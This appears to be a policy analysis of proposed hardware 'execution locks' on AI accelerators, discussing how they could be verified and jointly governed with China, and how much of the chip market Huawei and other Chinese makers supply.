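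Even at a cooperative foundry, someone would have to check that the lock worked, because a designer could include the right circuits and also a hidden command that disabled them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for verifying a chip from design through manufacturing, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several. A lock is harder to check than a limit on performance, because a test can measure how fast a chip runs but may never trigger a hidden command.

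CNAS warns that rules based on American tools and software encourage foreign companies to remove American suppliers from their production lines. A lock would add to that incentive, and each company that removed its American suppliers would weaken the foreign direct product rule in the long term.

### How Huawei obtained chips from TSMC

Huawei has already found a way around one foundry control. According to TechSpot, after sanctions stopped Huawei from working with TSMC, it gave its chip designs to Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which submitted them to TSMC as its own order. The resulting chip matched one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post. TSMC cut Sophgo off in 2024 after the allegations emerged.

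Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, and McGuire puts the figure at nearly 3 million over 2023 and 2024. Huawei's next model, the 910C, combines two dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million accelerators. About a quarter of the 910Cs failed during assembly, which would leave about 750,000.

In April 2025 the US government had still taken no official action against TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. Reuters' sources said that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. The precedent was Seagate's $300 million fine in 2023 for sending Huawei $1.1 billion worth of hard drives.

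The episode weakens the claim that allied control of foundries is secure, but it also supports the claim that Huawei lags. McGuire suggests TSMC may have made most or all of the dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C chips. If so, Huawei's strongest products at the time depended heavily on a foundry that was supposed to be closed to it, and SMIC was less capable than those products made it seem.

The Foundry Rule was meant to prevent a repeat, but CSIS still sees a risk that a company on the white list could act as a front for Huawei in return for a large payment. CNAS says that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and can be ready within days, while investigators may need years to expose it.

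An execution lock would be less vulnerable to the use of a front company. The sanctions on Huawei failed because TSMC did not know who the real customer was. If every advanced accelerator had to contain a lock, the customer's identity would matter less, since a front company would also receive locked chips. To get unlocked ones, it would have to deceive the foundry about the chip itself, by submitting a sham lock or describing the accelerator as another kind of processor. The second method may be easier than it sounds, since TSMC's engineers had Huawei's design and the order still went through.

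### Whether the lag will last long enough

Nobody can order a locked chip today, so the argument depends on how far outside chips will lag once locked chips are in use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the locking mechanisms, which would then take about 4 more years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the first locked chips would be ready between mid-2028 and early 2031, and the lock would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Huawei's 2026 chips are useful only as a guide to what Chinese companies will be able to make in those years.

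Ansari warns that by then it may be too late to impose a mechanism on the whole industry, which a government can do only while a few companies in friendly countries do the advanced manufacturing. Ansari estimates that this period will end around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Combining these two dates with the dates above gives four outcomes.

| Lock widespread by | Concentration ends about 2032 | Concentration ends about 2036 |
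|---|---|---|
| Mid-2032 | At about the same time | About three and a half years to spare |
| Early 2035 | About three years too late | About one year to spare |

The pessimistic date may be slightly too gloomy for an execution lock. It rests partly on progress in distributed training, in which developers train a model on computers in many places. Distributed training would make large projects harder to find, but a lock inside each chip would work wherever the chip was. The spread of manufacturing to China is a more serious threat to the lock.

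Expectations about how long outside chips will lag vary widely. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies would make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield as saying that self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away".

The EUV programme gives some guide to which is closer. A Shanghai start-up showed a prototype EUV light source in October 2026, with an output of only 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, which means late 2029 to late 2031 for the light source alone. Someone must then build it into a reliable machine, and a foundry must learn to make chips with it. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also judges that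 the remaining gap is large. Large numbers of Chinese EUV chips therefore look unlikely by mid-2032 but quite possible by 2035. Whether the lock arrives in time could depend on how quickly it is developed.

A lock might also help outside chips catch up sooner. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival country's innovation. A rule that blocked certain models on every foreign accelerator would give Beijing another reason to pay for domestic chips.

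The best reply to Ansari's warning is that governments don't have to wait for a finished lock. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates on exported chips, then making tampering visible to inspectors, then hardening later generations of chips. Petrie estimates that a firmware version would take a year, so a first, weaker lock would be ready by early 2028. CNAS adds that governments could require the security features in the most powerful chips early and leave them unused until they were needed. The hardware could then spread while officials were still deciding which models to approve.

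The original estimates may also be too long. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests taking about a year off the CNAS timeline for the best version, because work on secure hardware has advanced since 2024. That would move the latest date from early 2035 to early 2034. CSIS estimates that major changes to a chip's design and manufacture take two to three years. If the new chips then took four years to spread, the date would fall between early 2033 and early 2034.

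Locked chips may also need less than four years to spread widely enough if computing power matters more than the number of chips. If the computing power sold each year doubles and nobody retires old chips, growth in sales would steadily shrink the share of computing power in older, unlocked chips. After two years of selling only locked chips, participating makers would have locked 75% of all the computing power they had ever sold, and after four years 94%.

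Starting early has drawbacks. A firmware lock is easier to defeat, and a dormant one resembles what Chinese officials suspected was in the H20, so some buyers would object long before anyone switched it on. Even on a faster schedule, Huawei could still sell as many unlocked chips as its factories and memory suppliers allowed.

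## The argument that Chinese makers must be brought into the regime

If the United States and its allies alone decide which models a chip may run, China has good reason to keep making chips without the lock. Some researchers therefore want the governments of countries whose chipmakers are outside the regime to share in running it. The strictest version of this view is that the two sides should govern a lock jointly or not attempt one. There are detailed proposals for joint control, but they do not claim that a lock without China would be worthless.

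### How several governments could control one lock

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and three co-authors proposed in 2025. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The guarantee processor can produce signed statements about the AI chip's work, for example that a training run used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model or the data. It can also block certain kinds of work. In *Part III* of a series for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a rule that would act as an execution lock by letting a chip run only particular models with their protections against misuse switched on.

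The rules are software, so governments can update them as models and risks change. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, have cryptographically signed it. This prevents any single government from rewriting the rules or cancelling them on the chips it already has.

The number of signatures the chips require determines who controls the rules. Suppose five states hold keys: the United States, two of its allies, China and a Chinese partner. If three signatures are enough, the American side can change the rules without China. If the chips require four, either side can block a change.

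The effect of requiring four signatures also depends on whether they are needed to approve a model or to ban it. If a model needs four signatures before it may run, a disagreement keeps it off every locked chip, so Beijing could stop an American company from running its newest model in its own data centres. Washington would find that hard to accept. If a ban needs four signatures, a disagreement leaves the model available, so Beijing could protect any Chinese open-weight model, and the rule might never block the models that most worry Washington.

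Signatures don't help if one side suspects the hardware itself. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could design and make its own guarantee processor for the same device. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to compromise the device. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure, though they could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. This design is much more demanding than a firmware lock.

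### Which chips would need the mechanism

Aarne and Petrie distinguish targeted deployment from comprehensive deployment. Targeted deployment puts the mechanism only into chips of particular concern, such as those exported to a risky country or used to train leading models. Comprehensive deployment puts it into all new data-centre AI chips. In either case, governments could use the mechanism only to verify what chips do, or also to enforce rules.

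| | Targeted deployment | Comprehensive deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Some owners can prove how they use their chips, but the proof says nothing about other chips | Nearly all data-centre users can prove it, but a user can hide chips and refuse to answer |
| Enforcement | The chosen chips refuse forbidden work, but the user can move it to other chips | Even smuggled chips refuse forbidden work, so users need chips that never had the mechanism |

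An execution lock needs comprehensive enforcement, because under a targeted scheme anyone willing to break the rules could use other chips. Comprehensive deployment depends on the countries that can make AI chips, and Aarne and Petrie would ideally include all of them in the regime.

Consumer graphics cards would probably be exempt. A company or government that gathered enough cards for a large cluster would attract attention, and inspectors could ask distributors to show that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers. Small groups could still use the cards for inference or for further training. Aarne and Petrie consider this tolerable because such groups would be unlikely to have the weights of powerful models.

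That reasoning fails for open-weight models, whose weights everyone has. Even with China as a full member, an agreement with this exemption would let people run any forbidden model that fits on a graphics card. A better argument for the exemption is that people already have too many cards at home for anyone to realistically recall them, so a lock on new cards would do little to stop a determined user.

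Some data-centre chips would also lack the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of these chips and random inspections to check that nobody has combined them into a powerful undeclared cluster. Member states could ban clusters above a certain size or require owners to report them, and could lower that size if the inspections worked badly.

The same rules could provide a compromise with China. Huawei could keep selling unlocked accelerators if Beijing declared the data centres that used them and kept each cluster below an agreed size. This would hinder the secret training of a large model more than it would hinder a cyberattack by a hundred thousand AI agents, since the agents can run in separate clusters. It would not stop a single user from running a forbidden model.

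### Adoption and displaced demand

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that the main limit on hardware governance is adoption, not technical feasibility. He says the hard part is getting chip companies to take part before the law requires it. He names Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD but no Chinese company, although his argument implies that Huawei's participation would matter too.

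Gomes argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves demand elsewhere. Users turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit them. As evidence from export controls, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

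Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows them switching to another maker's chips. The smugglers' customers went to considerable trouble to get Nvidia chips, and the employees used public AI services, which is far easier than buying an accelerator. The argument that demand would shift to Huawei therefore needs evidence about chip buyers.

Gomes would begin with much milder rules than an execution lock. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body, and a chip that missed a report would lose some of its capabilities. The most capable models could run only as verified copies, which would be hard to enforce for models whose weights anyone can download. He warns that strict rules at the start would push users towards chips without controls. An execution lock is a strict rule, so his paper supports joint hardware governance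 more than this use of it.

### The comparison with the Montreal Protocol

Gomes argues that a regime can work without covering every chip, as long as it governs new chips while old ones go out of use. He compares this with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) over several years, with stricter standards for new production.

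The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is sound for old chips but not for chips from outside makers. Gomes assumes that all new accelerators carry the mechanism. If outside makers supply 10% of new computing power each year, the unlocked share of the world's total will fall towards 10% and then stop falling. If their sales grow faster than everyone else's, the unlocked share will rise again. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because nearly every country eventually joined, including the main producers.

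CFCs were also easier to replace. A refrigerator with a substitute chemical still keeps food cold, whereas a locked chip does less for its owner than an unlocked one. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of CFCs, so a 90% cut brings most of the benefit, but cutting unlocked chips by 90% might prevent very little misuse if the remaining 10% provided enough computing power for it.

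The treaty's early history is more encouraging. China and India did not sign in 1987. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and in 1990 they agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This shows that a regime can start without some important producers and bring them in later, which is evidence against the claim that a lock must be joint from the beginning. But the regime would need to penalize countries for staying out and reward them for joining.

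Aarne and Petrie also expect hardware mechanisms to start on a smaller scale. They say one country could use them to enforce its own export controls before other countries trusted the mechanisms. For a later stage, they suggest an arrangement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which members would follow common safety rules and together restrict what non-members could obtain.

If a country starts alone, its first design may be impossible to share. If the United States ran a lock with only American keys for five years, China would have little reason to believe that a new set of signatures had removed every backdoor. A country that hoped to bring China in later would do better to publish the design and leave room for a second guarantee processor from the start.

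### The sovereignty objection

Whoever controls a lock has power over everyone who owns the chip. A government could use it against a commercial rival or a foreign laboratory. Gomes takes this objection seriously, citing Vipra's warning that governments tend to extend surveillance technology to new purposes and Heim's observation that even allied countries might avoid chips that someone else can switch off.

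Gomes responds by proposing shared control. Switching off a chip or revoking its licence would require signatures from several parties. This requirement is modelled on the permissive action link, a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from being used unless more than one authorised person agrees. He would also keep a tamper-evident public record of every enforcement action, make the rules expire unless members renewed them, and give civil society organisations the right to challenge decisions.

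Shared control is a good answer to the fear that Washington would act alone, but it does less for countries that have no key. If the United States and China held all the keys, Brazil would depend on two foreign powers instead of one. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that other countries could trust a device with two rival processors only if they trusted the two blocs not to collude. Gomes wants bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur to have their own authorities for verifying chips and settling disputes. This would give smaller countries a role in applying the rules, but not necessarily a vote on which models to forbid.

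Sharing also creates a risk for the members. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state could secretly find a flaw that lets it free its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the update that would repair the flaw. For a time, it would be the only state without restrictions. Requiring fewer signatures would make such a repair harder to block, but would also make it easier for one bloc to outvote the other.

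### Why Beijing might refuse or agree

The H20 dispute showed how little Beijing trusts controls inside American chips, and relations over chips have not improved since. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, according to Jiemian's *All parties should join hands to promote AI development and governance* (2026, in Chinese). If Washington and its allies designed a lock and then asked China to adopt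 it, Beijing would probably see that as another closed circle.

Beijing would also care about which models the lock blocked. Chinese companies publish some of the best-known open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-source AI. The certificate rule from LessWrong would mainly restrict these models. Kramer's rule, which requires public weights, would favour them and burden American companies that keep their weights secret. Beijing could therefore accept a lock in principle but never agree with Washington on the rules.

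China would have allies on this point. Gomes describes open-weight models as one of the main ways for countries without large computing clusters to build their own AI capacity. Those countries would probably resist a regime that made such models harder to run, even if it gave them a vote.

China has its own interest in controlling dangerous uses. Its draft export controls from October cover model weights, and since 2023 it has required companies to register many public AI services with the authorities. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, by China's account, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in September that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further and called for talks on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts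 on AI development, governance* (2026). But such statements are easy to make, and they do not commit Beijing to letting foreign inspectors into SMIC's factories.

A joint lock would also give China a say over American AI. Aarne and Petrie point out that a mutual veto helps countries that are behind, because they can use it to bargain for slower progress or a share of the technology. The leading country therefore has the most to lose. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Someone who believes that has little reason to give Beijing a veto.

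### What the two governments have agreed

The talks of 2026 have dealt with much smaller steps. The US and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, Global Times, 2026). At a summit later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, writes that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

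Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these steps concerns what a chip may run. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open at the meeting.

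Exchanging test methods is the most relevant of these plans, because a joint lock would need both governments to agree on how to recognise a dangerous model. But Washington currently looks at least as reluctant as Beijing to go further. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump said in September he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

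A future administration that wanted a joint lock could offer China better chips in return, but that offer may be losing its value. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they are allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own. High-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment might tempt Beijing more, since Chinese chipmakers are short of both. But the equipment would also help China produce unlocked chips if it later left the agreement.

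### How inspectors could find hidden production

Huawei sells unlocked accelerators openly today, so nobody has to search for them. Hidden production would become a problem once China had joined and promised to stop. Aarne and Petrie propose then registering chip factories and some of their equipment, as well as chips and data centres. Inspectors would visit at random to check that production lines were not making undeclared AI chips and that the equipment was still where its owners had said.

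At factories that make locked chips, inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps one in a thousand. If a factory sabotaged the locks on 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance is under 10% for 100 devices and over 99% for 5,000. Sampling is therefore good at catching large-scale sabotage, provided that inspectors can recognise a sabotaged lock, but it cannot catch chips that a factory never declares.

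A declared factory might be a better place to hide production than a secret one. CSIS reported a 20% yield for Huawei's 910B, and a wafer holds about 80 dies. If the true yield rose to 25% while the factory kept reporting 20%, each wafer would produce about four unrecorded working dies, and 100,000 wafers would produce about 400,000.

To prevent this, inspectors would have to account for failed dies as well as good ones. Gomes describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar with nuclear material, measuring it and tracking it with the help of seals and cameras. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed locked devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and an agreement could extend this to faulty dies at the factory. Records of high-bandwidth memory would provide a second check, since the most powerful undeclared accelerators would need it.

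Intelligence agencies would have to find undeclared sites. Aarne and Petrie expect them to look for unexplained buildings in satellite images, front companies, and AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes. These methods are more likely to reveal a large data centre than a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. Violations of the Montreal Protocol were easier to detect because CFCs escape into the air, whereas hidden chips leave no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had risen, and measurements later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

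China could also leave the agreement openly. Its locked chips would stay locked, but the FlexHEG design can't stop a country with its own factories from making new chips without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie rely on other countries having time to respond before China could build up a useful number of them. They also suggest spreading the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. China is instead building up its own lithography machines, memory and foundries, so the longer negotiations take, the easier it will be for Beijing to leave.

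## How much of the chip market lies outside the regime

Chinese companies supply more than half of the accelerators sold in China, very few of those sold elsewhere, and roughly 5% of the AI computing power that chipmakers add worldwide each year. These are the shares outside the regime if Nvidia, AMD, Google and the other American makers all join. If Nvidia refused to adopt the lock, most of the world's new AI computing power would come from makers outside the regime, and Huawei's output would make little difference to the outside share.

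### Accelerators in China

Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before American export controls, according to its chief executive in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In 2025, it supplied only 2.2 million of the about 4 million accelerators shipped in China, according to counts by the market research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives IDC's total for the first half of 2026 as 2.008 million. The table shows each maker's share of the chips shipped, with the smaller makers' 2025 shares taken from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (August 2026).

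| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | 2% | 3% |
| Others, including AMD | 10% | 19% |

Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Huawei's growth is smaller when measured against the second half of 2025, when it must have shipped about 500,000. But nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks increased their shipments, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

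The last row of the table combines small Chinese firms with AMD, so the total share of Chinese makers can only be estimated. AMD had 4% of the market in 2025, and the investment research firm Bernstein expected it to reach about 12% in 2026, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). If AMD's share in the first half of 2026 was between those two figures, Chinese makers supplied between 54% and 62% of the accelerators shipped in China in that period.

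Accelerators that are not GPUs outsold GPUs for the first time, by 1.016 million to 991,000. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon made 95% of the non-GPU accelerators. A law that required locks only in "GPUs" would not cover non-GPU accelerators, including those Google designs for itself, so legislators would have to define the chips by what they can do.

### Huawei's claim to have passed Nvidia

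In September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that the company's Ascend accelerators were outselling Nvidia's in China. According to ServerNews' *Head of Huawei* (2026, in Russian), Huawei admitted that data on Nvidia's share were hard to gather and relied on figures it had obtained itself. Two weeks later, Reuters reported IDC figures that put Nvidia ahead by 106,000 chips.

Timing may explain part of the difference. IDC's count stops in June. Nvidia's shipments were falling and Huawei's were rising, so Huawei could have overtaken Nvidia over the summer.

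A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as an Nvidia sale. Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, and that Jensen Huang put its share at "zero" in May. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that H200 shipments had stalled because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad, while Washington required them to use the chips in China. The small batches Nvidia later delivered brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

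Yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators. Ifeng's *Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market falls to 34%* (2026, in Chinese) reports that IDC did not say which products these were, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. AdValorem says the count excludes those two chips, but gives no good evidence for this. IDC's and Huang's figures may plausibly differ because IDC includes chips that reached China through resellers and smugglers, and Huang does not. The broader count is more useful for assessing an execution lock, since smuggled Nvidia chips would carry the lock too.

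The ranking is different again by revenue. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If Nvidia's official sales in China are close to zero, Huawei is far ahead by that measure.

### From numbers of chips to computing power

Counting chips treats a weak accelerator and a powerful one as equal, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's theoretical peak calculations per second by those of Nvidia's H100.

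The best current estimate comes from Epoch AI, which expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would thus make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range of uncertainty, because the average Nvidia chip has almost four times the computing power of an H100 and the average Huawei chip about 0.6 times. These figures ignore memory and software, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software probably puts it further behind in practice.

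McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025. Under his high assumptions about Huawei's output, the company would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Both estimates compare only Huawei with Nvidia, so calculating all Chinese makers' share of the world total takes another step. In 2025 the other Chinese makers together shipped about as many accelerators in China as Huawei did. If that is also true in 2026, and their chips are as powerful as Huawei's, Chinese makers will produce about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Their chips are probably weaker. McGuire's figures imply that Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has about a third of the computing power of Huawei's 910C. If the same ratio holds for all the other makers' chips, the Chinese total would be about 1.2 million.

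American production also includes Google's accelerators, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second. Adding those two quarters to Nvidia's 23 million brings American production to at least 26 million in 2026, which leaves Chinese makers with roughly 4% to 6% of the total. Counting Amazon, AMD and the other two quarters of TPU shipments would lower that share slightly.

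This share is close to the 5% in the earlier example of 1 million unlocked chips among 20 million, but even a small share can be a lot of computing power. The biggest AI data centre operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, according to McGuire. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so Chinese makers' output for 2026 could fill at least four data centres of that size. A lock would not stop a government or large company with access to those chips from training a big model in secret, though the model would be well short of what the leading American companies could train.

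Old chips would not dilute these shares for long. By the start of 2026, the main makers had sold just over 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia's output in 2026 alone exceeds that total.

Inside China, chip counts could overstate or understate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, because nobody outside IDC knows which Nvidia products it counted. If all 678,000 were H20s, the weakened version that Nvidia designed for China, they would have the computing power of about 110,000 H100s. If they were all H200s, the figure would be about 680,000. Huawei's 572,000 chips had the computing power of about 340,000 H100s, based on its average for the year. So Huawei may have supplied three times as much computing power as Nvidia or half as much.

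### What limits Chinese output

Xu said in September that Huawei cannot make enough accelerators even for its Chinese customers. The reported price of its newest accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, has risen by about 20%. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on production for now, and its breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how the company has worked around the shortage.

| Accelerator | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
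|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the export ban or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips need no HBM but have lower memory bandwidth. Another third depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of it to run out in 2026. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and that may be too high, since Downing found in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

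IDC's figures are another reason to think 1.5 million is a little high. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half, so it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach that total. Without the 240,000 chips that need Chinese HBM, the total would be 1.26 million and Huawei would have to ship about 690,000 in the second half, which is much closer to its first-half pace.

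The other limit is SMIC, Huawei's foundry. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest GPUs. SMIC's yield is also a problem. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially as the die gets larger:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to improve the yield. If the larger die's yield is 20%, as CSIS reported for the closely related 910B, the formula gives about 38% for the smaller die. A wafer that fits 80 larger dies could fit about 133 smaller ones, so the number of working dies would rise from 16 to about 50. Each smaller die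 would do less computation, but the total area of working silicon would nearly double. The 950 comes from a newer process with its own defect rate, so the real gain may differ.

SMIC will matter more in 2027, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of TSMC dies in 2026.

### Accelerators outside China

Huawei has supplied some accelerators to foreign customers. According to ServerNews, Xu said that they were few and that Huawei had no plans to expand abroad for now, because Chinese customers came first. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026, in Hungarian) also says that the company plans hardly any exports.

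IDC counted 812,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 in total. Both numbers could be off by tens of thousands, but they make large exports unlikely.

Huawei plans to sell its Atlas SuperPoD, a system of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, in South Korea, according to Tom's Hardware, but reports of the plan do not show that a customer has received a system. A single system would use about half a percent of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. An industry analyst quoted in Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* said in August that Chinese chipmakers were "beginning to reach global markets", but gave no sales figures.

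As of December 2025, McGuire knew of no Chinese-owned data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. This suggests that Chinese cloud companies were not yet a major source of unlocked computing power abroad, though it does not cover foreign companies that buy Huawei's chips for their own data centres.

If Huawei exported 5% of its 2026 output, that would be 75,000 chips, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or less than 0.2% of what American makers produce. A lock on American chips would therefore cover almost all new accelerators outside China, which is a strong starting point for a rule meant to limit large-scale misuse.

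Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, which covers chips from five major makers. Washington could therefore regulate the owners of most accelerators directly, as well as the companies that make them.

### Consumer graphics cards

American companies also dominate graphics cards for personal computers. Nvidia sells the large majority, AMD most of the rest and Intel a small number. A lock that all three adopted would cover nearly every new card sold outside China.

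Moore Threads is the best-known Chinese company that makes such cards. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million), up 147% from a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025, according to Global Times. The company nearly broke even, cutting its net loss by 96%. It attributed the growth to demand for AI and to sales of its Kuae computing clusters. Both the clusters and its flagship product, the MTT S5000, are for data centres, so gaming cards probably contributed little to the increase.

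As a rough upper limit, Moore Threads would have sold about 1 million graphics cards in six months if all of that revenue had come from cards at $250 each. The true number must be far lower, and the world buys tens of millions of cards a year. A buyer who wanted an unlocked card could probably get one, but Moore Threads could not supply even a tenth of Nvidia's and AMD's customers without greatly increasing production.

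Moore Threads' revenue is also small for a Chinese AI chipmaker. Cambricon, which makes accelerators and no gaming cards, took in 5.996 billion yuan in the same six months, more than three times as much. Because AI customers are waiting for chips, Moore Threads has good reason to use its limited factory capacity for accelerators. Unlocked gaming cards could therefore stay scarce for years, even if locks on other cards raised demand for them.

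### Forecasts and how they have fared

Several forecasts about Chinese chips have already missed by a wide margin. The outcomes below are based on IDC's figures for shipments in China and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's output.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | China makes 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | Huawei alone made about 800,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | Huawei finishes 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 | About 800,000 |
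| Bernstein, December 2025 | In China in 2026, Nvidia has 8% and Huawei about 50% | 34% and 28% in the first half |
| McGuire, December 2025 | Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026, or 2 million on high assumptions | On course for up to 1.5 million |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | Foreign makers have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026 | Nvidia alone had 34% of accelerators in the first half |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | Chinese makers supply 90% of China's market | 54% to 62% in the first half |
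| IDC, October 2026 | Shipments in China grow by 19% in 2026, while GPU shipments fall by 9% | Growth of about 5% in the first half |

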